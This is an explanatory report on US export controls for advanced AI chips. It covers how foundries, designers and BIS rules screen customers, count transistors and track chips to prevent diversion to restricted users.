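# Verifying the end use of advanced chips: customer screening by suppliers and tracking of individual chips

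## How an advanced AI chip is made, sold and controlled

Advanced AI chips are the processors used to train and run large AI systems. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs) such as Nvidia's H200, which carry out many simple calculations at once and which cloud companies install by the thousand in data centres. The United States began to restrict their export to China in October 2022 and has widened the restrictions several times since. These restrictions work only if someone can find out, after the sale, who operates a chip (the end user) and what they run on it (the end use). Diversion is the transfer of a chip to a user, place or use that its export terms do not allow.

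There are two main ways to verify how advanced chips are used. A supplier can check its customers before it makes or sells the chips, or each chip can carry an identifier that lets someone track it after delivery.

Governments care who buys advanced AI chips because buyers can use the same chip for very different purposes. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, lists cyberattacks, biological weapons design and mass surveillance as uses that worry US policymakers. According to the paper, as of December 2024 neither exporters nor officials had a reliable way to know who held an exported chip or how the holder used it, so the US government applied its controls to every shipment above a given performance level, including shipments to harmless customers.

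### From layout file to rented computing time

A chip designer such as Nvidia draws up the circuit and owns the design, but usually has no factory. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts the cost of designing a leading AI GPU at more than $500 million for the 5-nanometre generation of manufacturing. When the design is ready, the designer sends a layout file to a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, with a manufacturing agreement and a purchase order.

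The foundry prints many copies of the layout on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Each copy is a die. As of 2023, TSMC of Taiwan made over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors, according to CSIS. The foundry has possession of the wafer while it is in the factory, and the designer normally buys the finished wafers, which arrive with production and test records. Contracts differ on exactly when ownership passes.

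A packaging company then saws the wafer into dies, mounts one or more of them beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and tests the result. US rules use the term OSAT, for "outsourced semiconductor assembly and test", for such companies. The packaging company typically works for a fee on dies that someone else owns, and its records are work orders, test results and packing lists. For many AI chips, the foundry also does the packaging and testing.

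Until the finished chip is first sold, it has few owners, all specialists who deal with one another repeatedly. A server maker then buys packaged chips, or boards that already carry them, and builds them into computers. It may sell these directly to a data-centre operator, or to a distributor that resells them, sometimes to another reseller. Each sale produces a purchase order, an invoice and shipping papers, but each seller normally sees only the documents from sales to its own customers. Some large cloud companies shorten the chain by buying chips from the designer and paying a server maker only for assembly.

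The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, defines several parties to an export. The purchaser is the party abroad that agrees to buy the goods, and the ultimate consignee is the party that finally receives them. One company may be both. An intermediate consignee, such as a bank or freight forwarder, may also act as an agent and help deliver the goods. The company named on the order may therefore not be the one that operates the chips, even when all the paperwork is accurate.

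An application for a licence to export the most powerful chips must include a purchase order or an equivalent contract. Under the August 2026 text of the rule, in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, BIS will generally license no more chips than the order covers. The applicant must also state the total processing performance of all items on the application.

The chip then goes into a data centre. Its operator may own the servers, lease them, or rent out floor space, power and cooling to a company that owns them. Many operators sell computing time, and some cloud companies, called "neoclouds", do little except rent out AI chips. Their customers never own the chips. They have a service contract, an account and a monthly bill, and may live on another continent. The chip's sales records end with the operator, so they don't identify the remote user who decides what the chip computes.

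### What US law restricts

The controls apply even to chips that never enter the United States. As CNAS explains, they cover any AI chip above the performance levels if it contains American components or if its maker used American tools or software. This includes the chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

In BIS's list of controlled goods, entry 3A090 covers advanced chips and entry 4A090 covers the computers that contain them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the chip entry around two paragraphs, .a and .b. The main measure is "total processing performance" (TPP), which is essentially the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 16,000. Some rules also use memory bandwidth. When BIS relaxed its policy on some sales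 to China in January 2026, it limited the change to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, which include the H200 and AMD's MI325X.

Whether a listed chip needs a licence depends on its destination and recipient. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters needed a licence for about 40 countries before November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing a higher than normal risk of diversion. It also exempted recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, as long as the government receives certain reports.

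Since November 2023, a company headquartered in China, or with a Chinese parent, has needed a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a January 2025 rule moved part of this requirement to another section of the regulations, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule's new compliance requirements. Companies were therefore unsure for a year whether the older limit still applied. BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that it did, and a spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the guidance only clarified requirements in place since 2023.

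A licence requirement can amount to a ban, depending on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses an application unless the applicant gives it a strong reason not to; under "case-by-case" review, it starts without that presumption. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for H200-class exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, subject to a long list of conditions. It kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites elsewhere. A Chinese firm could therefore have a better chance of a licence for a data centre in China than for one in Malaysia.

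To qualify for the easier review, the applicant had to confirm that the chips were not for a military or military-intelligence end use or end user, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. It also had to confirm that no military end user would get remote access to them.

### What it means for a supplier to know

Several of these limits apply only if the supplier "knows" of the forbidden use, but the word has a wider meaning in law than in everyday speech. BIS's definition of knowledge of a circumstance includes "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of facts, so a salesperson who doesn't ask about the use because they suspect the answer can legally count as knowing it.

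NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes how an exporter of chip-design tools agreed in July 2025 to pay $140 million to US authorities over sales to China. The exporter pleaded guilty in the criminal case. Its settlement with BIS was based both on what it actually knew and on what it had reason to know, including what it was aware was highly probable.

Suppliers therefore watch for red flags, warning signs that require them to inquire further before proceeding. One red flag under the November 2026 rule is a data centre's refusal to give enough information about its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The standard is hardest on suppliers who ignore such signs. Where a control depends on what the supplier knew, a supplier who asked sensible questions and received convincing lies has a good argument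 that it did not know.

### Four questions about one chip

Verifying end use involves four separate questions: what the chip is, who holds it, where it is, and what it is doing. For example, under the January 2026 conditions for H200-class exports, a single licence file had to address all four.

BIS required a US-headquartered laboratory with no stake in the deal to physically test the chip and confirm its processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which the chip exchanges data with other components). The laboratory could test a sample from each batch, but it had to review every shipment before export.

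The exporter also had to obtain a description of the ultimate consignee's customer checks and pass it to BIS, and describe the physical security around the chips. It had to rule out military and weapons uses and list any intended cloud customers that were located in, or belonged to companies based in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. If the consignee rented out computing time, the exporter also had to verify that nobody would pass the weights of models trained on the chips (the numbers that make up a trained model) to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.

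These answers are not equally reliable. A laboratory with no stake in the sale measures the chip, but nearly all the other information comes from companies that want the sale to go through, and much of it is about what they intend to do. BIS, however, reserved the right to check the certifications by any method it thought appropriate.

Knowing what a chip is, who holds it and where it is does not establish how it is used. Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia holds a licence for a thousand H200s and installs them at the address on the application. A laboratory has tested the model, the company still owns every chip, and a visiting inspector can count them all. If the company then rents them to a customer that could not have obtained a licence to buy them, their end use changes even though their owner and location do not. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture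 Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) opens with much the same case, a chip that is lawfully installed abroad and never moves.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips after BIS tightened its controls on China. Data centres there supplied computing power to Chinese firms that could not lawfully buy the chips, and for some years this appeared to be legal. Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide such firms with more than a set amount of computing power.

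### Customer screening and chip tracking

Customer screening means checking a buyer's identity, ownership and stated purpose before a sale. The chip trade calls this "know your customer" (KYC), a term borrowed from banking. In the simplest check, an exporter compares the buyer's name with the Entity List, BIS's roster of foreign organisations that cannot receive controlled goods without a licence. In a fuller check, the exporter also traces the buyer's owners and considers whether the order makes sense for its business. Foundries and packaging companies screen too, but their customers are chip designers, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out separate procedures for them. Screening addresses who will hold the chip, but its use is covered only by a stated purpose, which may be true on the day of sale and false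 a year later. The method's weak point is newly created companies. According to CNAS, a smuggler can set up a shell company online within hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators can need years to expose it and put it on the list.

Chip tracking means giving each chip an identity and following it after delivery. The identity can be a serial number in a register of owners, or a secret key inside the chip that lets a distant computer confirm it is the chip on record. Tracking may also include checking that the chip is where its owner says it is. In the location check CNAS describes, servers in known places send the chip a short message and calculate the farthest away it could be from how long its reply takes. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location check in exported AI chips. Tracking shows who holds a chip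 only if each new owner registers, and a location check alone doesn't show what the chip is used for. Critics cited by CSIS give the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be used by an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

A real case shows how customer screening and chip tracking could complement each other. A smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before sending them on to China. Screening had to detect a shell company that had no record against it. The inspection found the chips in the right place because they had not yet been moved. Repeated location checks might have exposed the later move, if the chips had supported them and had stayed connected to a network.

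If the smuggler had left the chips in Malaysia and rented them out, no location check would have caught it. To find out what a chip is doing, someone has to see the operator's records or get a trustworthy report from the chip itself. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes a protected area of the chip that would produce such reports, letting a user prove, for instance, how much computation a training run had used without handing over the data. According to the paper, commercial versions of that technology do not generally withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. The scheme would also need a way to track who owns the chips and, in some settings, inspections to detect tampering.

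## What foundries and designers can tell from an order

The foundry is the first supplier to see an order for a new chip. It receives the complete physical design and measures the wafers it makes, so it knows more about the silicon than anyone except the chip designer. The designer receives orders later, when server makers and distributors ask to buy finished chips. An order can contain enough information for either supplier to catch some false descriptions of the chip, but it can't alone show what someone will eventually run on it.

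### What a foundry receives and measures

| What the foundry has | What it reveals about the chip | What it leaves open about the application |
|---|---|---|
| Layout file | The position of every transistor and wire on the die | Which programs will run on the circuit |
| Process node (the generation of manufacturing technology) | How small the transistors are | The type of product: phones, cars and AI servers all use advanced nodes |
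| Die area | With the node, a rough transistor count | What the transistors are for |
| Memory interfaces | Whether the die can connect to HBM, which suits it to data-heavy computing | Whether the data belong to a chatbot, a climate model or a weapons simulation |
| Die-to-die interfaces | Whether the die can join others in one package | What the complete chip will be and who wants it |
| Wafer volume | The largest number of chips the order can yield | Who will buy them |
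| Packaging and shipping instructions | Which company handles the dies next, and sometimes the planned package | Everyone who handles the chip after that company |

The process node is a weak clue to a chip's end use because so many kinds of products use advanced nodes. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC reported that 7-nanometre and newer processes brought in 74 percent of its wafer revenue. It attributed the demand to smartphones, cars and internet-connected devices as well as high-performance computing, a category that includes PCs, tablets, game consoles and base stations along with AI servers. These categories are for investors, and TSMC's engineers presumably know more about any one product.

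Order volume helps to distinguish prototypes from products. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 175 dies of 333 square millimetres each, so 1,000 wafers would yield at most about 175,000 dies. That could supply several large data centres or a line of desktop computers.

At the other extreme, several customers can share one wafer to test their designs. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025), the US chip industry's response to BIS's foundry rule of January 2025, puts such runs at a few hundred dies per design. The association argued that this was too few to support AI applications and asked BIS to exempt shared wafers. As a fallback, it suggested lighter requirements for up to 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per end user in each batch. The argument is reasonable for a single run, but a customer could place the same small order repeatedly or through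 several companies, and the foundry would have to notice that the orders were connected.

Shipping instructions may reveal more about the customer than about the chip. Two of the questions in the questionnaire that BIS attached to the rule are whether the order names a freight forwarder as the final destination and whether anyone appears to be overpaying. A foundry can answer both without opening the layout file.

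### Why BIS settled on counting transistors

In the January 2025 rule, BIS preferred two measures that it thought a foundry could verify, the process node and the transistor count. The foundry knows the node because it runs the process, and it can establish the transistor count together with the packaging company. The design file would give a clearer picture of the chip's use and performance, but BIS preferred the other measures because contracts could forbid a foundry to analyse such confidential material and because performance is hard to assess from a design file anyway.

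The difficulty follows from how BIS calculates TPP, its main performance measure. It counts each multiply-accumulate operation, in which a circuit multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, as two operations:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

Suppose a die has 150,000 multiply-accumulate units that work on 16-bit numbers, and each completes one operation per clock cycle. At 1 gigahertz, they perform 150 trillion operations a second, which gives a TPP of 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800. At 2 gigahertz, the TPP is 9,600. The layout shows the units, if someone can recognise them, but the clock speed depends partly on the finished product's voltage and cooling, which the layout doesn't determine. BIS also tells companies to assume the highest operating rate that the manufacturer claims in its brochure, so the official figure may come from the company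 whose description the foundry wants to check.

A transistor count is easier to obtain. BIS lets the foundry multiply the area of the die by the transistor density of the process, meaning the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre. The rule gives no densities for particular processes, so suppose that one fits 90 million. A die of 333 square millimetres, about 18 millimetres on each side, then has:

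90 million × 333 = 29.97 billion transistors

This count is just under 30 billion transistors, the main cut-off in the rule, and it depends heavily on density. A die with 150 million transistors per square millimetre reaches 30 billion at 200 square millimetres, while one with 45 million per square millimetre would have to measure 667 square millimetres.

The calculation gives an upper limit on the number of transistors, because it assumes that the designer has packed the whole die as tightly as the process allows. BIS acknowledges that the result may be far above the true count. A foundry can therefore trust a low result, but a high one may be a false alarm. For borderline cases, BIS allows the foundry to make a more accurate count from the layout file with standard design-checking software, though some contracts may bar the foundry from analysing that file.

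Even an exact count depends on which transistors are included. Chip layouts contain "dummy" transistors, which do no computing but help keep etching and polishing even across the die. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that BIS had given no guidance on them and asked it to exclude them. BIS's instruction to count "both active and passive" transistors seems to include them.

Transistor count is also an imperfect substitute for performance. Designers can use transistors for multipliers, on-chip memory or other functions, so two chips with the same count can differ greatly in TPP. An earlier BIS red flag concerned products with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, but BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. The industry association wanted an exemption for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it thought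 were unlikely to be used for AI training.

### When two small dies become one large chip

A customer can stay below a transistor limit by dividing the chip. Suppose it orders dies with 20 billion transistors each, well below the 30-billion cut-off. At 90 million transistors per square millimetre, each die measures 222 square millimetres. The foundry sends the wafers to a packaging company, which mounts two dies side by side and connects them. The finished chip has 40 billion transistors, which is above the cut-off.

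Combining dies in one package can also take performance over a limit. Under the January 2025 text, BIS controlled data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their "performance density", the TPP divided by the die area, was at least 5.92. A 222-square-millimetre die with a TPP of 1,500 does not meet this test because its TPP is too low. Two of these dies in one package have a TPP of 3,000 and a total area of 444 square millimetres. Their performance density is about 6.8, so the packaged chip needs a licence wherever the entry requires one.

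BIS cited a similar scheme as one reason for the rule, and it defined the relevant count as the total across all advanced logic dies in the final package. A foundry that saw a die-to-die interface in the layout would know that the customer might combine dies. The Semiconductor Industry Association treated such connections as equivalent to HBM when it suggested which small chips BIS could safely exempt. But makers of ordinary computer processors also combine dies, so the interface is only a reason to ask about the package.

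A foundry that packages its own chips can check their transistor count. One that ships wafers elsewhere has to rely on the packaging company, which hasn't yet made the chip when the wafers leave the foundry. The association pointed out that the packaging company can vouch only for the planned design at that stage, and that it needs technical details from the foundry to do so. The association also argued that a company that only tests chips cannot confirm the transistor count, because only the company that assembles the package can check it.

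The association wanted lighter duties for its members, but its point about timing is still valid, because a customer could change the package design after the wafers had shipped or have another company package some of the dies.

### Whether foundries could see more

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how governments could enforce an agreement to limit AI research, including research on better chips. It is more optimistic than BIS about what foundries know, saying that the few leading ones have "significant visibility into chip design". It also argues that inspectors could infer performance from a design or by taking a finished chip apart. Whether this optimism is realistic depends on what a foundry can extract from the layout file.

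The first step would be to convert the shapes in the file into a netlist, a list of the chip's logic gates and the connections between them. This is laborious for an outsider. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on reverse engineering of chips, describes the usual procedure. The analyst removes the package, often with acid, and strips the die layer by layer. An electron microscope photographs each layer in small tiles, and software joins the tiles and identifies the wires and transistors. The review found a widening gap between the chips that academics study and those made with the newest manufacturing processes.

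A foundry can extract a chip's netlist directly from the layout it already has, as *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019), an overview of the field, and *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) both point out.

The second step is to work out what the gates do together. The netlist of a finished layout is "flattened", so it no longer shows how the designer divided the circuit into blocks. Designers work in register-transfer level (RTL) code, a more readable description of how data move through the chip. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026) presents a system that uses commercial language models to rebuild such code from a flattened netlist, without a specification or a working chip. The paper lists foundries among those who could use the method. The system's tools can prove that the recovered code is equivalent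 to the netlist if the user knows what each gate does, which a foundry normally should.

It is uncertain how well any of this would work on a chip with tens of billions of transistors. According to Karadağ and colleagues, much research on netlists makes unrealistically convenient assumptions. The 187 papers had produced only 30 published sets of tools, images or other materials, and the reviewers could reproduce the key results with seven of those sets. The other attempts failed because data and other materials were missing, so those results may be correct, but they are a poor basis for a legal duty.

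A foundry could, however, check an AI chip's performance without understanding the whole design. It would need to find the multiply-accumulate units, count them and determine their bit length. These units should be easier to recognise than control circuitry that occurs once, because an AI chip may repeat them many thousands of times. The foundry could then estimate the TPP for any plausible clock speed, which could expose a customer who declared a TPP of 1,000 for a die with enough multipliers to reach 5,000. Contracts that prohibit the analysis may therefore be a bigger obstacle than the technical difficulty.

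Customers have good reasons for those contracts. The papers on reverse engineering treat the foundry as a possible attacker, because the same analysis could reveal trade secrets or show where to insert a malicious circuit. TSMC promises never to design or sell chips under its own name, so that customers don't have to worry about it competing with them. Because it made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025, it would have to automate most of the checking. A contract could permit a few automated counts and prohibit all other analysis. Customers would then reveal less about their designs, and the foundry might still find the worst misdescriptions.

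### Why the design doesn't show the end use

Even a foundry with complete access to a GPU's design would learn only what operations the chip can perform, not whether it will be used for civilian or military purposes. The same multiplications and additions can be used to translate text, forecast the weather or design a missile, and the operator chooses among these uses by loading software after delivery.

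Buyers of field-programmable chips can rearrange the logic after the sale, so the foundry makes a general array of circuits without knowing how buyers will configure it. BIS includes these chips in entry 3A090 if they are powerful enough.

The legal classification of some chips also depends on facts absent from the silicon. In the January 2025 text, a chip with a TPP below 4,800 came under entry 3A090 only if its maker designed or marketed it for data centres. A chip with a TPP of 3,000 and a performance density of 6.8 would therefore be covered as a data-centre accelerator but exempt as a graphics card for games, even if the two products used identical dies. To tell them apart, a foundry would need to know the designer's sales plans. BIS therefore had foundries presume that advanced logic chips were for data centres until they had specified evidence to the contrary.

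Special-purpose designs offer more hints about a chip's application, though they don't identify the user. A low-power chip with inputs for a dozen cameras probably belongs in a vehicle or a robot. A chip that can calculate only one cryptographic function has few possible uses. Circuits for processing radar signals might suggest a military customer, but air traffic control and weather services also use radar.

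The customer's business can be a better guide to a chip's end use than the design. BIS's initial list of approved chip designers included defence contractors such as Raytheon and L3Harris as well as Realtek and MediaTek, which mainly supply consumer electronics. If an established company orders a chip, the foundry can check whether the chip fits the company's other products. A new company has no such record, so the foundry has to rely mostly on the company's own account of its plans.

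### What TSMC says about its view of users

TSMC said in its annual report for 2024 that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses the final products and how, so it could not fully ensure that nobody would divert them. In 2025, the Taipei Times gave the example of mobile chips that TSMC makes for Qualcomm and MediaTek, which phone makers such as Xiaomi then put into their products.

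TSMC repeated the statement in its next annual report, published in 2026, and extended it. It wrote that export controls often depend on features or performance that foundries "may not be able to verify independently". TSMC was thus admitting uncertainty about the chips themselves, as well as about what happens to them after they leave the factory, which the earlier statement covered. It also named its customers among those who might divert chips, where it previously referred to "business partners".

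TSMC made these statements in a discussion of legal risks, where it has an interest in stressing what it cannot know. In October 2024 it had told the US and Taiwanese authorities that a chip it made for one customer might have reached a restricted company (the Sophgo case). But its account agrees with BIS's on the main points, and BIS had no reason to make excuses for foundries.

Other parts of the 2026 report suggest that TSMC knows more about its largest markets. TSMC plans factory capacity with its customers and with "our customers' customers", and ten customers supplied 78 percent of its revenue in 2025. It also says that companies that make complete systems increasingly design their own chips and order them directly. If such a company installs the chips in its own data centres, TSMC's customer is also the operator. TSMC probably knows much less about many of its other 524 customers.

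### What a designer sees when it sells finished chips

A designer such as Nvidia knows what its chips can do but is uncertain where they are going. If a server maker orders 2,400 GPUs, the designer sees the model, quantity, price and delivery address. At eight GPUs per server, the order is enough for 300 servers, which could all go to one data centre or to thirty companies. A distributor may order chips for stock before it has found a buyer, in which case nobody yet knows who the end user will be.

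The designer can ask for an end-use statement, a signed declaration of who will operate the chips, where and for what purpose. If the buyer is also the operator, the person who signs should at least know these details. A distributor can usually only pass on what its own customer has told it.

The designer can check some parts of the statement. For example, 300 servers that draw roughly 10 kilowatts each need about 3 megawatts of electricity, before cooling. The designer can ask whether the named data centre exists and has that much spare power. A satisfactory answer makes the address plausible, but the operator could still resell the servers or rent them to somebody else.

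Requests for technical support can help a designer correct its sales records. If an operator gives a chip's serial number when reporting a fault, requesting a replacement or asking for help with software, the designer may discover that the chip was sold to a different company. This evidence is patchy, since many operators contact the server maker first, and an operator that wants to conceal its chips can keep spare parts or pay for repairs elsewhere. It also arrives after the sale, as does any data the chips send back.

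A designer knows most about a chip's end use when it sells directly to the operator or uses the chip itself. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were on BIS's initial list of approved designers, and all four run their own data centres. When they keep the chips they design, they don't have to rely on a distributor to identify the operator.

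## The US rules for foundry customer screening

Before a foundry ships wafers, it has to know whether US law controls the chips on them. The customer is best placed to tell it, but may have a reason to lie. BIS has tried twice to reduce foundries' reliance on the customer's word. In 2023 it gave them a warning sign to look for. In January 2025 it told them to treat every logic chip made with a modern process as a controlled AI chip until someone BIS trusted showed otherwise. It amended the 2025 rule in April and November 2026.

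### Red Flag 19

BIS (2023) gave foundries their first numerical test in a rule that took effect on 17 November 2023. Under Red Flag 19, a foundry had to treat an order as suspect if the product would contain more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, whatever the customer claimed about the product's performance. The foundry then had to ask about the end use, the end user and the destination. If the answers did not resolve the concern, it was supposed to ask BIS for an opinion or apply for a licence.

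By January 2025, BIS had decided that the 50-billion-transistor threshold was too high, because chips with fewer transistors could exceed the performance limits without triggering the red flag. Customers could also avoid the red flag by having a packaging company combine dies and add HBM after the wafers left the foundry.

A red flag only requires a supplier to inquire, and a foundry gets most of its answers from the customer. BIS concluded that a foundry should no longer confirm a chip's legal classification "by solely relying on the attestation" of a party to the deal.

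BIS also used the Entity List. In October 2023 it added 13 Chinese organisations involved in developing advanced chips, and in January 2025 it added another 16 organisations, two of them in Singapore.

### What a foundry must presume

The January 2025 rule was an "interim final rule", which takes effect while the agency is still collecting public comments. Companies had to comply from 31 January 2025. The rule applies to logic chips, which process data rather than store it. It covers those made on a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process and those with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the wafer.

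When exporting such a chip or transferring it to someone in the same country, a foundry or packaging company must presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a, the strictest paragraph of the entry. It must also presume that the chip's maker designed or marketed it for data centres.

The presumption doesn't bind anyone else. Nvidia, for example, classifies its finished GPUs by their actual performance.

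A foundry that can't overcome the presumption must follow all the licence requirements for 3A090.a chips. In January 2025 this meant a licence for any destination in the world. That requirement came from a separate rule BIS issued the same week, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion ("AI Diffusion Rule"). CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* treats the two rules as a pair, with the AI Diffusion Rule aimed at the diversion of finished chips through third countries and the foundry rule aimed at Chinese firms that obtained chips directly from foundries.

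### Relying on the designer

Under the January 2025 text, a foundry can overcome the presumption in three ways. The simplest is a datasheet or other statement from the designer that gives the chip's TPP and performance density and shows that the chip falls outside 3A090.a. The foundry can accept this only from a designer that BIS has "approved" or that counts as "authorized".

The published list of approved designers began with 33 companies. To join it, a company must tell BIS who owns it, what business it does with governments and armed forces, which advanced chips it expects to design, how powerful they will be and what they are for. It must also agree to visits by US officials. A committee from several government agencies reviews the application and can later revoke the approval. Companies can't apply if they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5,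 BIS's list of countries under US arms embargoes, which includes China. A rejected applicant faces no new restrictions.

Authorized designers do not need to have passed this review. Under the original text, a designer qualified until 13 April 2026 if it had its headquarters in Taiwan or in Country Groups A:1 or A:5, which are mostly US allies. Neither the designer nor its ultimate parent could be located in Macau or a D:5 country, and the designer had to agree to supply information for the foundry's reports to BIS. After that date, it would also have to apply for approved status, and its authorization would end 180 days after the application.

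BIS reasoned that these governments share its interest in preventing diversion and that companies there are less likely to misstate a chip's performance. It also noted that designers in these places provide the vast majority of foundries' revenue, so most trade could continue without licences. But BIS still lets foundries accept a customer's word about a chip's performance if the customer comes from one of these places. A front company in Germany with well-hidden Chinese owners could qualify, unless the foundry's other checks exposed it.

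### Counting transistors in the finished package

If the designer is neither approved nor authorized, its datasheet is not enough, and another company must attest to the total number of transistors on all the advanced logic dies in the finished package. The foundry can do this if it packages the chip itself outside Macau and the D:5 countries. Otherwise, a packaging company on a second BIS list must do it. That list began with 24 companies, including the packaging specialists ASE and Amkor and the foundry operators TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

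These are the totals that overcome the presumption:

| Year of export | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | Below 30 billion | Below 30 billion |
| 2027 | Below 30 billion | Below 35 billion |
| 2028 | Below 30 billion | No higher limit given |
| 2029 onwards | Below 30 billion | Below 40 billion |

HBM therefore makes no difference to the limit until 2027. The later increases presumably allow for growth in ordinary phone and computer chips. BIS may have meant the 35-billion limit to last through 2028, but it wrote only "completed in 2027", so a cautious foundry would go back to the 30-billion limit for 2028.

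BIS made a worse error in another passage. Its explanation of the rule tells foundries to presume a chip is controlled if its transistor count exceeds the limit, but BIS wrote "below 30 billion" at the corresponding point in the regulation. Taken literally, this would require foundries to presume that small chips are controlled, and it would contradict the two packaging routes set out just above it. The explanation leaves little doubt about what BIS intended, but companies have to comply with the regulation.

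### The vetting form and the quarterly reports

A foundry must complete a "Know Your Customer" form for each authorized designer. The form has 21 yes-or-no questions, and any "yes" that the foundry can't explain is a red flag.

Seven questions are about whether the company is genuine. The foundry must check, for instance, whether the customer has a website, whether its telephone country code matches its address, and whether a supposedly civilian company shares a site with a military facility. It must also compare the customer's company filings with its description of itself, since a firm that claims to be large may have reported only a handful of employees.

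The foundry then checks names and addresses against the Consolidated Screening List, which combines several US lists of restricted parties. It has to look at the customer's parents, subsidiaries and ultimate owners, and at whether the customer shares senior managers or technical leaders with a listed company. The remaining questions about the transaction include whether the quantity is too large for the customer's size, whether the stated end use fits the customer's business, whether the customer has refused to answer questions about end users, and whether money is coming from a third country with no other part in the deal.

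A new shell company can easily pass many of these checks. The questions about technical staff and order size are harder, because a company that orders thousands of wafers of a complex chip should have engineers who could have designed it. None of the questions requires the foundry to examine the design. Only a few concern end use, and for those the foundry relies on what the customer has told it.

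The foundry sends the form to BIS with a quarterly report on the 3A090.a chips it has sold to authorized designers, including chips it must presume fall under 3A090.a. The report lists the designer's name, address and contact person, the product names, any known model numbers and the quantity sold. The first reports were due on 31 May 2025. BIS gave this job to foundries because only a few can make such chips, and they work with a far larger number of designers and packaging companies.

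These reports could help BIS notice a small designer whose orders suddenly grow, or one that places modest orders with several foundries. They don't have to name the designer's customers, so BIS would still have to investigate to learn who received the chips. Approved designers are exempt from the reports.

BIS expected the rule to produce 375 more licence applications a year. It also estimated that the new requests and reports would add 1,704 submissions and 385 hours of work, or about 14 minutes per submission. That is far too little time to trace the owners of an unfamiliar customer, though it may be enough to complete the form for a familiar one.

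### Three invented orders

Suppose three orders reach a foundry in Taiwan in February 2026, all for a process that fits 90 million transistors into a square millimetre.

For example, an Israeli start-up might order a phone processor with a die of 110 square millimetres, which gives a count of 9.9 billion transistors. The start-up isn't an approved designer, and it can't become an authorized one because Israel is outside the qualifying country groups (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The foundry therefore can't rely on the start-up's datasheet, however low the stated performance. But if the foundry packages the processor itself in Taiwan, it can attest that the count is below 30 billion, and the presumption no longer applies. A German start-up with the same design could use its datasheet, but the foundry would have to vet the start-up.

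If Nvidia, an approved designer, orders a processor with a TPP of 16,000, the foundry can rely on Nvidia's datasheet, which shows that the chip does belong in 3A090.a. The chip is still controlled, but Nvidia's approval makes it eligible for certain licence exceptions, which let an exporter ship without applying for a licence if it meets set conditions. Under one of them, the foundry could send the chips to a private server maker outside the D:5 countries and Macau, as long as the company had no parent company in any of those places and would use the chips only for development, production or storage. The server maker would then need to consider the licence rules for its own customer, and the foundry's records would not establish who was going to run the servers.

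Suppose a designer that is neither approved nor authorized orders a die of 100 square millimetres and asks the foundry to send the wafers to a packaging company that is not on a BIS list. Each die has 9 billion transistors, less than a third of the limit. The foundry still has to presume that the chip is controlled, because nobody whose word BIS accepts can confirm how many dies will go into each package, and four would exceed the limit with 36 billion transistors. The foundry needs a licence unless the designer switches to a listed packaging company or has the foundry do the packaging.

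If an authorized designer placed the same order for small dies, its datasheet would be enough, whichever company packaged the chips. How strict the rule is therefore depends more on who designed the chip than on what the foundry can measure.

### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) accepted that export controls were necessary but argued that this rule covered many harmless chips. Its proposed exemption for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors would have cleared the phone processor immediately. It might also have cleared the small dies in the third order, which someone could combine into a much larger chip. The association offered a narrower version for chips without HBM or an equivalent such as a die-to-die connection. This version is more convincing, since dies that can't exchange data quickly make a poor AI chip when combined. The foundry would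 still have to check the layout for such connections.

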